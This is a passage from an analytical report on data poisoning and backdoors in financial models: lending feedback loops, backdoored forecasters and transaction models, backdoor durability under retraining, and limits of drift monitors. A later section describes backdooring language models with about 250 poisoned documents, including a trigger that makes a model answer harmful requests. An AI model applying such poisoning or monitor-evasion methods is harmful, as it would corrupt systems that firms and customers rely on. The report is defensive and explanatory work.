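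Poison with no consistent direction does much less harm. Hu and Duan find that it tends to average out, even if the attacker poisons every update, as long as each change stays within a limit. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2025) reports the same weakness in earlier attacks on federated learning. The dishonest participants agreed with each other within each round, but they might push a parameter up in one round and down in the next, undoing their own changes. The paper's own attack pushes in the same direction every round.

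A hundred equal pushes in one direction move a parameter by 100 steps, while a hundred of the same size in random directions typically move it by about ten. A dishonest bank contributing to a shared fraud model could easily keep pushing in one direction. A trader would find this harder, because selling after each purchase pushes the price back.

The ceiling is weakest for things that honest data no longer cover. In Liu and Ditzler (2023), *PACOL*, the attacker waits until a model has learned a task and moved on to others, then adds a small share of malicious examples, such as 1%, to the later data to make the model forget the first task. Mislabelled examples of the old task did far more damage this way than in the same kind of attack on a model trained all at once. The attacker supplied only a small share of the overall data, but that share included all the new evidence about the old task.

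The other version of the attack alters only the inputs and keeps every label correct. This makes it harder to detect, but the attacker must know the model's parameters. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies a more plausible attacker, who has access to the data for one task and never sees the trained model.

A lender's model could be vulnerable to this kind of forgetting if the lender stopped offering a type of loan for a few years but kept updating the model on its other loans. When the lender started offering that loan again, it would have few recent clean records to offset any poisoned ones.

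Results from language models cast further doubt on the idea that clean updates steadily remove poison. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model for three passes over data containing poisoned examples of reasoning, then for three more passes over an equal amount of clean data. The attack remained effective. They think the model had learned the bad reasoning as a general concept, which clean examples on other subjects would not contradict. For hidden triggers, even the share of data that is poisoned can be a poor predictor of an attack's success. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds that the number of poisoned examples matters more, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) finds that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect.

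One round of clean training on a language model is very different from a year of weekly updates to a fraud detector. But networks adapted from a large pretrained base, like Ant International's, may retain the effects of old poisoned data for longer than a moving average would.

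## Can a model's own decisions keep a poisoned belief alive?

As Zeng and colleagues argue, a model's decisions help determine which records its replacement learns from. The damage from poisoning could therefore continue after every poisoned record is gone. The danger is greatest when a wrong decision produces no evidence that it was wrong, which is usually the case when a model refuses a good customer but not when it accepts a bad one.

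### Three feedback loops

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. This selective labels problem can affect most of a lender's data. According to *Hidden Tails* (2026), LendingClub issued 53,367 loans in 2012 and rejected 337,277 applications, so 86% of the applications have no repayment outcome.

Once the poisoned loans leave the training window, their effect depends on how the lender handles the missing repayment outcomes of the applicants it refused. A model retrained from scratch has no records of the refused type, so it scores those applicants like the most similar people the lender has lent to, which may end the problem. A model retrained from its previous parameters (a warm start) can keep the old estimate because no new data contradict it. Some lenders instead label every rejected applicant as a bad risk, so each refusal adds a record that supports the next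 one. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes this simple technique as popular in credit scoring.

Fraud detectors can create the same loop when they block honest customers. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues say in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) that firms commonly reuse blocked cases as examples of fraud, although nobody can confirm that they were fraudulent. The loop is much weaker when a detector wrongly passes a stolen-card payment, because the cardholder can dispute it.

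Some crimes, such as money laundering, often have no victim to report them. Suppose a bank's investigators review only the transfers that its money-laundering model flags. If poisoning makes the model treat one route as safe, nobody reviews transfers on that route. The bank then records almost no laundering there, and the next model trained on those records learns that the route is safe.

A trading model can change the outcome it predicts, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls an outcome feedback loop. Suppose poisoning has taught a model that a certain pattern of orders comes before a price rise. The firm buys whenever the pattern appears, and its purchases push the price up during the five minutes used to measure the label. The new record shows the pattern followed by a rise, so the next model learns the same rule. Unlike the lender, the trading firm keeps getting data about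 its mistake, but its own trades partly produce those data.

### Five updates at an invented lender

All the figures in this example are invented. Every quarter, 1,000 people of one type apply for a loan, and 8% of them would default. The lender retrains its model each quarter on the latest three quarters of loans and refuses applicants of any type with a predicted default rate above 15%. If it has no recent loans to a type, it keeps its previous estimate. The example assumes, for simplicity, that the lender learns each loan's outcome by the end of the quarter.

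In the quarter before the first update, an attacker takes out 300 loans as this type of borrower, defaults on all of them and never returns. The table compares a lender that refuses everyone above the threshold with one that approves a random 5% of the people it would otherwise refuse.

| Update | Poisoned loans in the window | Predicted default rate, no random approvals | Predicted default rate, 5% approved at random |
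|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 300 | 20.0% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 300 | 29.2% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 29.2% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 29.2% | 8.0% |

The estimate gets worse after the attack has ended. Honest loans leave the window each quarter, and few or no new ones replace them, so the attacker's defaults make up a growing share of the remaining loans. At the fourth update the poisoned loans leave too, so the lender without random approvals has no data on this type and keeps its last estimate. Over the five quarters after the first update, it refuses 5,000 people, 4,600 of whom would have repaid.

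The other lender makes 50 random loans a quarter, and about four of them default. The random loans are too few to outweigh 300 poisoned ones, so they barely change the estimate until the fourth update, when they are the only loans of this type in the window and the estimate returns to 8%. Counting each random loan 20 times, since it represents 20 applicants, would hold the estimate at 16.4% for the second and third updates but wouldn't bring it below the threshold any sooner.

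Random checks work less well for rare events. If 1% of the 10,000 transfers on a route were laundering, a random review of 200 would find two on average, with a 13% chance of finding none. The bank would also have to calculate the laundering rate from only the 200 transfers it reviewed. If it counted the other 9,800 as clean, the route would still look almost perfectly safe.

### When a shock fades

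A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They asked where repeated retraining leads in such cases. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the data that result from using that model. Each new model is the best fit to the data that its predecessor produced:

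θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t)

"Performative Prediction" proved that retraining settles on a single set of parameters under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, with a constant β limiting how abruptly its slope can change. It must also be bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere. Finally, changing the parameters by one unit must shift the data by at most ε, where ε is less than γ/β.

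The proof also shows how quickly a shock fades. If two otherwise identical banks start with different models, one of them poisoned, each retraining multiplies the gap between the models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, at most about 3% of the gap remains after five retrainings.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a high prediction makes the outcome low and a low prediction makes it high, so the models alternate between the two forever. A poisoned estimate therefore won't necessarily survive when the conditions fail.

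Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed that even strong feedback need not preserve the starting model's influence. In the simplest version, the average outcome is s + b·f, where f is the current prediction, s is the part of the outcome that the model doesn't affect, and b is the strength of the feedback. If the firm also penalises large predictions by an amount δ, the next prediction is

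f_(t+1) = (s + b·f_t) / (1 + δ)

Each update multiplies the first model's influence by b/(1 + δ). With b = 1.5 and no penalty (δ = 0), an initial error would grow. With the same b and δ = 1, it shrinks by a quarter at each update, although the penalty also changes the size of the predictions.

This result assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, whichever model the firm uses. The invented lender breaks that assumption, so its estimate can settle at two values. At 8%, the lender makes loans and keeps measuring 8%. At 29.2%, it makes no loans and the estimate stays there. A shock that leaves the estimate just below 15% fades, but one that pushes it just above can last. That small difference cuts the number of loans in a quarter from 1,000 to zero, the kind of jump that Perdomo and colleagues' third condition rules out.

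In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved that a model's own decisions can keep a mistaken belief alive even if applicants never react to the model. Their example has two types of applicant, all of whom repay, but the lender's one-parameter model can't give both types a high score. If the lender starts by refusing the larger type, which makes up 90% of applicants, it sees only the other type's repayments, and retraining pushes the parameter to its most extreme permitted value. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, retraining would lead it to accept everyone.

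They also simulated 400 rounds of lending, with 100,000 applicants in each. Training only on accepted applicants left the model further from where it should have settled than their own method did, which makes cautious assumptions about refused applicants. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as training on the latest accepted applicants alone. Keeping more history may therefore be a poor substitute for learning how refused applicants would have behaved.

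The trading loop is more likely to fade. Suppose the poisoned model predicts a 0.1% rise after a meaningless pattern, and the firm's purchases push the price up by 0.03%. If the push is proportional to the prediction, the next three models predict 0.03%, 0.009% and 0.0027%. If the firm's purchases are proportional to the prediction but their effect follows the square-root rule used earlier, the predictions are 0.03%, 0.016% and 0.012%, then level off at 0.009% instead of reaching zero. A firm trading Google shares would stop buying at the third of these models, because a predicted rise of 0.012% doesn't cover the usual spread of 0.0124%. The false rise would then disappear from its data.

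Feedback could be stronger if many firms relied on similar models, as in the self-fulfilling crash argument. *Performative Market Making* (2025) describes a theoretical market in which the price moves towards a dominant model's valuation. The stronger this effect, the more closely prices match the model's predictions, whether or not they are right.

### Feedback in real data

Pombal and colleagues measured the blocking loop on more than 500,000 applications to open accounts at a large bank. They retrained a fraud detector over four monthly steps and labelled as fraud every application that earlier models had blocked. At each step they set the detector to block 5% of honest applicants, according to these partly false labels. By the last step, the true share of honest applicants blocked had roughly tripled, and it had reached about 30% in the older age group. The bank would still have believed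 it was 5%, because it counted many of the honest applicants it had blocked as fraud.

No attacker was involved, but someone who made a type of honest customer look fraudulent could benefit from the same loop. Dropping older training data seemed to narrow the gap between the true and apparent error rates, so a rolling window may help even when the firm itself creates the false labels.

In credit, the better-documented error is the opposite of the invented lender's. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of lending and found that models trained only on accepted applicants were too optimistic. The share of model-approved loans that would go bad appeared to be 1.4% when the model was tested on accepted loans, but was 21% when it was tested on applicants representative of everyone who applied. A lender that tests its model only on loans it made could therefore miss serious errors in how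 the model judges other applicants.

They also examined real small loans made in Spain by Monedo, which had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it had approved normally. Selection can't explain the whole gap, because even if all 18,047 rejected applications in the data had become bad loans, the overall rate would have been only 58%. The random sample probably came from a riskier group of applicants, or the data left out some rejections.

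The most complete measurement of a price loop comes from housing. Zillow, a US property website, publishes home value estimates that it calculates partly from recent listing and sale prices. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) tracked homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh and used sudden changes in Zillow's algorithm to isolate the estimates' effect on prices. A 1% higher estimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733%. For a given asking price, a 1% higher estimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.081%.

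Each step in the loop passed on less than the full change, so errors should shrink with each pass. When Fu and colleagues raised Zillow's estimates by an average of 20% in a simulation of 10,000 homes, prices returned to normal after about 60 weeks.

They then compared areas where the start of the pandemic had unexpectedly raised prices with areas where it had unexpectedly lowered them. In May and June 2020, asking prices were 4.3% higher in the areas with the upward shock, after allowing for other differences. By November and December, the gap was 2.3% and no longer statistically significant. But the gap in Zillow's estimates fell only from 4.8% to 4.0%, and it lost significance partly because the measurements were noisier. The real data are therefore weaker evidence than the simulation that the effect fades.

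Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, argue that overestimates and underestimates of home prices may not cancel out. If Zillow's estimate is too high, the seller asks for that price. If it is too low, informed buyers bid the home up to its true value, and Zillow concludes that the neighbourhood has become more expensive. Both errors then raise later estimates. This result follows from their assumption that homes never sell for less than the estimate, which could hold only in a persistent seller's market. Their simulated estimator also repeats the same mistake at every sale, so the simulation gives little evidence about whether the effect of a single shock would last.

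### Deliberate attackers in a loop

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a financial model's own decisions can sustain the effects of a one-off poisoning attack. The closest work is Paladini and colleagues' bank-transfer simulation, but their attackers kept sending transfers, so the results don't show what effects would have remained after they stopped.

Outside finance, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines models that train repeatedly on their own outputs while an attacker tries to move them gradually away from users' real preferences. Hardt's analysis also covers language models trained on a mix of real text and their own output, and identifies when the first model's influence disappears.

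The mixture matters because fresh data gradually reduce the error, as with the warm starts described earlier. If each model exactly reproduced the patterns in its training data, and 20% of those data were always fresh and clean, each round of retraining would remove 20% of the remaining error, whereas with no fresh data the error would persist indefinitely.

### Evidence the model doesn't control

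Financial firms get a lot of evidence from outside their own models. Cardholders dispute payments, auditors examine cases the model passed, and refused borrowers may repay another lender, which can improve their credit bureau records. Other traders can profit by selling to a firm whose model predicts false price rises. This evidence makes a permanent mistake less likely, as long as the firm trains on it.

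A firm can also gather evidence deliberately. Ant International, as described earlier, let all of one business's payments through for eight weeks. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes an online lender that approved every application for three weeks, although it normally approved only 37% of first-time applicants. This showed how everyone repaid, but such tests can be expensive. If 66% of 50 random $2,000 loans went bad, as at Monedo, the lender could lose up to $66,000.

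Guessing the missing outcomes is cheaper but less effective. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, their best method of guessing outcomes for rejected applicants recovered only about a quarter of the performance lost by ignoring them. Guessing would be even riskier after an attack, because a poisoned model might supply the guesses.

Trading firms already have a reason to estimate how far their own orders move prices. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey et al., 2023) found that overestimating how quickly this effect fades can turn profits into losses. A firm with a good estimate could subtract its own effect from the labels before retraining.

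*Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the effect of a firm's trades on prices is hard to estimate from ordinary trading records, because the same news can lead the firm to buy and the price to rise. *Algometrics* (2026) shows that a firm can recover the short-term effect in a simple linear market if its own trades vary in a suitable way. Deliberately varying some orders would serve the same purpose for a trader as approving loans at random would for a lender.

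Random approvals protect much less while an attack continues. Suppose the attacker in the invented example returns and submits 83 applications every quarter, planning to default on any loan they get. About 15.05% of all applicants of that type would then default, and a random sample would show the same rate on average. That rate is just high enough to keep the whole type above the 15% threshold. The attacker would also keep the money from about four loans a quarter.

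## Do hidden triggers survive later updates?

A backdoor can go unused while a model makes thousands of ordinary decisions, so the chargebacks and repaid loans that correct other mistakes may not remove it. Researchers have planted backdoors in price forecasters and in models of bank customers, usually by editing the training data directly. Few then updated the model to see whether the backdoor lasted. The best evidence on whether backdoors survive updates comes from image, text, weather and electricity data.

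### How a trigger gets into prices and payments

Suppose a model reads the last 12 prices of a share and predicts the next 12. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs training examples in which a small, distinctive wiggle in the last four of those prices comes just before a chosen pattern, such as a steady rise. Training reduces the model's average error, and predicting a rise after every wiggle lowers the error on those examples. If the wiggle is rare in clean data, this rule hardly affects the model's other forecasts.

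In payment data, the trigger can be a short sequence of purchases. Card networks give each type of shop a merchant category code, so a bank can store a customer's history as a string of codes, such as those for a supermarket, a petrol station and a chemist. The attacker pairs one or two unusual codes at the end of the string with the output they want.

The attacker must later reproduce the trigger in live data. A bank customer can do this by shopping in the right places. A trader has much less control over prices and must commit to each step of the pattern before knowing where the price will be. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same constraint for road traffic. A hacker who wants a sensor to report a certain value at a certain moment must choose the value beforehand. The paper's attack therefore builds each trigger from the data that came just before it.

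An imperfect copy of the trigger may not activate the backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that backdoored language models mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger. This precision makes a backdoor harder to discover by accident. But if price forecasters were equally precise, a few trades by other people could change the pattern enough that it no longer works as a trigger.

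### Backdoors in forecasting models

Lin and colleagues made the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several related series at once. They used three road traffic datasets, one weather dataset and one dataset from electricity transformers. They chose 3% of the time steps as places to inject poison and altered 30% of the series there. At each place, they wrote a trigger into four time steps and replaced the next seven with the pattern they wanted the model to predict.

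The measure of success was the average gap between the model's forecast and the attacker's pattern. On one traffic dataset, the gap fell from 35.6 for clean models to 17.5 for backdoored ones, while the error on ordinary forecasts rose only from 17.3 to 18.2. Across the five datasets, the gap fell by 44 to 84%.

The comparison favors the attack because the clean models were never given inputs containing the trigger. Some of the reduction could come from the trigger directly affecting any forecaster, as in an evasion attack, rather than from the poisoning. The elaborate trigger design also mattered less than the main result suggests. On the same traffic data, randomly generated triggers reduced the gap to 22.0, about three quarters of the full improvement, although they had no effect on one of the three models tested.

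The 3% figure also understates how much data the attacker changed. Each injection covers 11 time steps, so without overlap the attack would alter a third of each affected series, or about 10% of all values in the dataset. The attack still worked at half that rate.

Lin and colleagues' attacker edits the stored data, so these changes cost nothing, but a trader would have to pay for them. In the earlier example of a model trained on 60 days of five-minute prices, poisoning 3% of the 4,680 rows would take about 140 injections, and the trader would have to control about 980 price changes after the triggers. At the costs estimated there, controlling those changes would lose the trader about $109 million on the heavily traded share and about $182,000 on the thinly traded one, not counting the cost of the triggers.

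In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the attack from 12-step forecasts to forecasts of up to 720 steps. One of their seven datasets is financial, with daily exchange rates for eight currencies against the dollar from 1990 to 2016. By default they poisoned 10% of the training examples, though 1% was enough in a test on electricity data. On the exchange rates, the average gap between the forecast and the attacker's target across six types of model fell from 0.55 for clean models to 0.20 for poisoned ones. The older method, which they ran for comparison, reduced it only to 0.51.

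This is the closest of these forecasting experiments to finance, but the attacker is an outside company that trains the victim's model, not a currency trader. The company alters both the victim's data and the training procedure. Later it must also get the trigger into the model's live inputs, for example by breaking into a data feed. An attacker with that much access to the feed could do a lot of damage without a backdoor by falsifying prices, as Nehemya and colleagues' experiment showed.

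In both attacks, the false pattern starts at the beginning of the forecast. In *Beyond Immediate Activation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made it start later, with a different delay for each series. The delay is a few steps within a single 12-step forecast, so the result doesn't show whether a backdoor can stay dormant through several retrainings. Their attacker can edit the whole training set but doesn't know what kind of model the victim will train. They used traffic, weather and electricity data, and again poisoned 3% of time points and 30% of the series.

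On the weather data, their best version reduced the gap to 3.5, compared with 23.2 for the older method. But its error on ordinary forecasts was 15.6 instead of 10.7, which a careful firm might notice. A second version had a gap of 3.7 and kept the ordinary error at 10.8. The improvements on traffic and electricity data were smaller. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want a model to predict a share price rise several days ahead, but they did not test this on share prices.

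An attacker can also make a model predict the chosen pattern without making money from it. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied power grids that use forecasts to plan operations. They found that pushing a forecast towards a simple preset pattern didn't necessarily increase the grid's losses, so they chose patterns by how much damage each would do. Similarly, a trading firm might ignore a false forecast if the predicted rise were too small to cover its costs or its risk limits prevented the trade.

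### Backdoors in customers' transaction histories

*Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2024) tested backdoors on three public datasets of bank customers' purchases, which covered about 3,900, 30,000 and 722,000 customers. The models used sequences of merchant codes to predict whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to, or whether they were married.

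In the simplest attack, the researchers added rare codes to the end of 10% of the histories and reversed those customers' labels. One to three codes were usually enough to create a backdoor, but some runs failed, especially with certain types of network. In the data on customers leaving the bank, one or two rare codes worked as well as four or five common ones. In one dataset, one type of network learned the trigger only when it came at the very end of the history, so a few ordinary purchases afterwards might have disabled it.

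The stealthier versions of the attack need more than poisoned data. In one, the attacker starts with the bank's clean model and changes only the numbers that represent two rare codes. The model then treats every customer without those codes exactly as before. When the codes were present, the model was wrong 82 to 86% of the time when predicting marital status, but only 41 to 67% of the time when predicting whether customers would leave the bank. The clean models were already wrong 36 to 45% of the time on that second task, so at the low end of the range the trigger may have had little effect. Another version succeeded 95 to 99.9% of the time, but the attacker had to add parts to the network.

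A bank customer could produce the trigger in this study far more easily than a trader could produce a price pattern, but would find the labels harder to control. Customers can decide whether to leave, but they can't change the bank's record of their age. Poisoning 10% of the largest dataset would take about 72,000 customers. None of the models predicted fraud or loan defaults, and Ermilova and colleagues didn't update them afterwards.

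But a backdoor might last longer if its trigger uses a rare code. Networks like these store a list of numbers for each code, and training normally adjusts that list only when the code appears in the data. If honest customers almost never use a code, clean updates may leave its numbers nearly unchanged. Those updates would still change the rest of the network, so the backdoor could fade anyway.

### The Trading Devil attack

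*Trading Devil* (Mengara, 2024) tested backdoors in music classifiers, so it offers no evidence about backdoors in trading models. Mengara used mathematical models of interest rates and option prices to shape the sound of an audio trigger, then added the trigger to music clips and tested seven networks originally built for speech. The data were 1,000 clips of 30 seconds each, divided into ten genres such as blues and reggae. With less than 1% of the training data poisoned, all seven networks gave the attacker's chosen genre for every triggered clip.

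The paper's conclusion describes the attack as focusing on "financial time series modeling", but only the formulas come from finance. The data contain no prices, trades or loans. The paper also calls the attack clean-label, meaning that the labels stay correct, although its published procedure replaces some of them. A 100% success rate on fewer than ten poisoned music clips may be relevant to speech systems, but it is very little evidence about a bank's models.

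### What happens when clean training continues

Li and colleagues found that backdoors faded from image classifiers as training continued on clean data. To see which parts of a network change during continued training, Guo and colleagues taught an image classifier five tasks in turn, each with two new kinds of object. After the first task, they picked 200 neurons that were important to it and another 200 at random, then measured how much each group's weights changed over the next four tasks. The important neurons' weights changed by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.36 for the random ones.

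This difference arises because the network used mostly different neurons for different tasks. The overlap between any two tasks was at most 6.4%, so learning a new task barely affected the neurons that mattered for the first. A backdoor that relies on those neurons is therefore much more likely to last.

Guo and colleagues' own attacks need either tampered code or control of the training for one task. The one-task attack adjusts the stable neurons directly and leaves all other training untouched. It worked on about 90% of triggered images on average, and on at least 82% for every combination of network, dataset and update method. When the model sorted newsgroup posts by topic, the attack averaged 93% success over ten tasks and still worked 85% of the time on the last one.

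The three standard backdoors used for comparison did worse. They weakened considerably as the models learned new tasks, but they did not disappear. The claim that they failed after two or three new tasks comes from a demonstration with a single picture of a dog, which the backdoored models at first labelled as a cat and later recognised correctly. Across all the test images, the same three attacks still succeeded 73 to 75% of the time, averaged over five tasks. Even if they had worked perfectly during the first two tasks, they must have averaged at least 55% over the other three.

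It's hard to say whether a backdoor would fade faster or slower in a fraud detector than in these experiments. Each new task in the experiments introduced new kinds of object, whereas a monthly fraud update repeats the same task with somewhat different payments. The parameters would probably change less, which would help a backdoor survive. But all the update methods tested were designed to stop the network from forgetting old tasks, and they may have preserved the backdoor too. A backdoor would not have that protection at a firm that simply continued training on new data.

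Xiang and colleagues ran a more relevant test on forecasting models. They trained backdoored models for ten more passes on clean data and measured how much of the backdoor's effect disappeared. The table shows the results for two electricity datasets and one weather dataset.

| Share of the original training data used for clean training | Effect removed, hourly electricity | Effect removed, 15-minute electricity | Effect removed, weather |
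|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52% | 18% | 20% |
| 10% | 65% | 29% | 34% |
| 20% | 81% | 57% | 66% |
| 50% | 89% | 86% | 95% |

One month of data is less than 2% of a five-year history, so a single monthly update might remove only a small part of a backdoor. Repeated updates would remove more. New data might also work better than the reused data in this test, because Li and colleagues found that backdoors fade faster when the data change. But the firm couldn't tell how much of the backdoor remained from the accuracy of its ordinary forecasts, which stayed close to that of a clean model whether or not the backdoor was still there.

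### Durable backdoors in shared models

Members of a federated learning group normally send in changes to the shared model's parameters, so one of them can attack the model without tampering with anyone else's code. Research on durability doesn't fully support Zeng and colleagues' claim that such a backdoor persists after the attacker leaves. *Neurotoxin* (2022), by Zhang, Panda and colleagues, starts from the observation that backdoors in federated models often fade once the attacker stops taking part. Their attacker sees which parameters the honest members change most and puts the backdoor in the others.

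This method uses much the same idea as hiding a backdoor in stable neurons, but it requires far less access. It roughly doubled how long backdoors lasted in a range of image and language tasks. A backdoor that normally fades in weeks would still fade in weeks, although that may be long enough for a fraud.

A backdoor's durability may matter less to a dishonest bank than to an attacker with a hacked phone. A system that trains on millions of phones selects only a few for each round, so the attacker may get few chances to contribute. A group of ten banks would probably include every member in every round, so a dishonest member could keep restoring its backdoor. The lending platform in the credit-scoring attack described earlier had the same opportunity.

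### Retraining from scratch, warm starts and repeated attacks

The gift card backdoor, in which a price ending in 37 cents raised the share of stolen-card payments approved by 55 percentage points, shows how much the retraining method matters. Suppose the fraudster makes all 600 honest purchases in June and then stops. One company retrains from scratch every month on six months of data. Another starts from the previous model and trains only on the latest month, and each clean update removes 20% of the backdoor's remaining effect, a figure invented for this example.

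| Months after the purchases | Gain when retraining from scratch | Gain with a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 points | 55 points |
| 3 | 55 points | 28 points |
| 5 | 55 points | 18 points |
| 6 | 0 points | 14 points |
| 12 | 0 points | 4 points |

Retraining from scratch keeps the backdoor at full strength for longer but then removes it completely, while the warm start weakens it immediately but takes a long time to remove it. Guo and colleagues' stable-neuron attacks could make the values in the warm-start column fall much more slowly, but they couldn't affect the other column, because a model built from new parameters has no old neurons to hold a backdoor. Nor could they affect a decision-tree model that a firm rebuilds from recent records every month.

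The fraudster can avoid both declines by continuing to buy these gift cards. Buying 100 a month would keep 600 in a six-month window and would cost about $500 a month. To the company, this sustained effect would look the same as a backdoor that lasted without further purchases.

Using the backdoor also generates fraud labels that weaken it. Suppose the fraudster makes 1,000 stolen-card payments ending in 37 cents and 850 of them pass. Together with the 600 honest purchases, the company now has 1,450 completed payments with the trigger. If disputes arrive as quickly as they did at Ant International, the company will have labelled about 560 of these (39%) as fraud after 30 days, and the model will still let such payments through. After 60 days the number will be about 730 (just over 50%), and the model will start blocking them.

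A more patient fraudster could avoid this. If they made only 500 stolen-card payments and 425 passed, the fraud rate would never rise above 41%, even after every cardholder had complained. They could use the trigger again after making additional honest purchases.

A price forecaster is retrained on the actual price within minutes, so each use of the trigger weakens the backdoor in the next model, unless trades by firms that believed the false forecast push the price up. Lenders find out much later whether a loan is repaid, so other applicants could use the same trigger in the meantime.

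### How many documents does it take to backdoor a language model?

Banks and trading firms also use language models to read news, filings and customers' messages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities, found that an attacker doesn't need an enormous number of poisoned documents to backdoor a language model, even though these models learn from so much text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. A successfully backdoored model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

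In these experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The researchers point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. How rare the trigger is probably matters too. If no legitimate document contains the phrase, every document containing it comes from the attacker, however much other text the model is trained on. Without a trigger, as in the original gift card attack, the attacker has to outweigh the similar records that other people keep adding.

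The near-constant number of documents needed to plant a backdoor doesn't measure how long the backdoor lasts. In the main experiments, the poisoned documents were spread throughout training, so no model finished with a long period of training on clean data. The researchers tested survival separately, on a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

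The backdoors' success rates started near 100% and slowly fell. How fast they fell depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned text with the clean text. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three mixtures, so they drew no general rule. But the result shows that two backdoors can work equally well when planted and last for very different lengths of time.

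They also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share when they adapted a finished model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to new instructions. There, the trigger made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Later work, including the *Homeopathic Learning* and *Thought-Transfer* results described earlier, also gives little reason to rely on dilution. But the largest model in the near-constant study is small by current standards, so the number of poisoned examples needed for today's leading models could be different.

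For a financial firm, the result is most relevant to the base model it buys or downloads. Almost anyone can publish 250 web pages, although getting them into a developer's training data is less certain. The attacker doesn't need to control separate labels, because a language model learns to predict the text itself. Planting a backdoor is much harder when the firm then trains its own classifier on news stories labelled with later share prices, because the price has to move as the attacker planned after each use of the trigger.

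If a bank starts from the same backdoored base model every month, any part of the backdoor that one month's adaptation removes will return the next month. Switching to the developer's next base model might not solve the problem. If the poisoned pages are still online, the developer may collect them again and train the new model on them, without any further work by the attacker.

The near-constant result could also matter for models that learn from market messages as language models learn from words, like the one Bismuth and colleagues trained on Google's order book. Traders write those messages, and a few hundred unusual order sequences would be easy to miss among six million a day. But an order book is much noisier than text, and other traders' messages would constantly interrupt the attacker's sequence. Researchers could test whether this is a real danger by planting such sequences through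 ordinary orders, then continuing to update the model on clean days.

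## Can poisoned data be caught before the model learns from it?

To stop poisoned data before a new model goes into use, a firm can limit how much any one customer contributes, filter out unusual records, wait for complaints to arrive, or test the new model against an old one. Each of these can stop a crude attack, but a patient attacker is harder to stop. Firms retrain their models to keep up with changes in the data, so a check that rejects everything unusual also rejects much of what the models need to learn.

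### Telling poisoning from real change

Suppose a bank checks the average card payment every week before retraining and raises an alarm if it's more than 5% above a reference value. The average starts at $100. In one year, an attacker adds large payments that raise the average by 4% a week. In another year there is no attacker, but the average rises by 1% a week as customers spend more before Christmas. The bank can recalibrate the monitor every week, using last week's average as the reference, or it can compare each week with a fixed reference set from before the first week.

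| Week | Average during the attack | Average during honest growth | Alarms with weekly recalibration | Alarms with a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $104.00 | $101.00 | None | None |
| 2 | $108.16 | $102.01 | None | Attack |
| 5 | $121.67 | $105.10 | None | Attack and honest growth |
| 10 | $148.02 | $110.46 | None | Attack and honest growth |

The attacker raises the average by almost half without triggering the recalibrated monitor, because each poisoned week becomes the standard for the next. The monitor with a fixed reference detects the attack in the second week, but by the fifth week it also flags legitimate growth, and it continues to do so until someone resets the reference. If staff reset the reference after every alarm that seems harmless, the attacker can still shift it, but more slowly. An attacker who raised the average by only 1% a week would produce exactly the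 same averages as the Christmas shoppers.

Some firms also use drift alarms to decide when to retrain, which gives an attacker another opening. If poisoned records set off the alarm, the new model will learn from them.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) ran into the same difficulty in *ANTIDOTE* when they studied gradual poisoning of a network monitor. Their six months of real traffic changed so much that the ordinary detector didn't work consistently from week to week, even without an attack. They therefore tested their multi-week attack on simulated traffic with no long-term change, explaining that the detector can't distinguish harmless drift from poisoning.

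Hu and Duan's proof about consistent poisoning suggests that better statistics alone won't solve this problem. The bank needs information that the averages don't contain, such as who made the payments.

### Limits on each contributor

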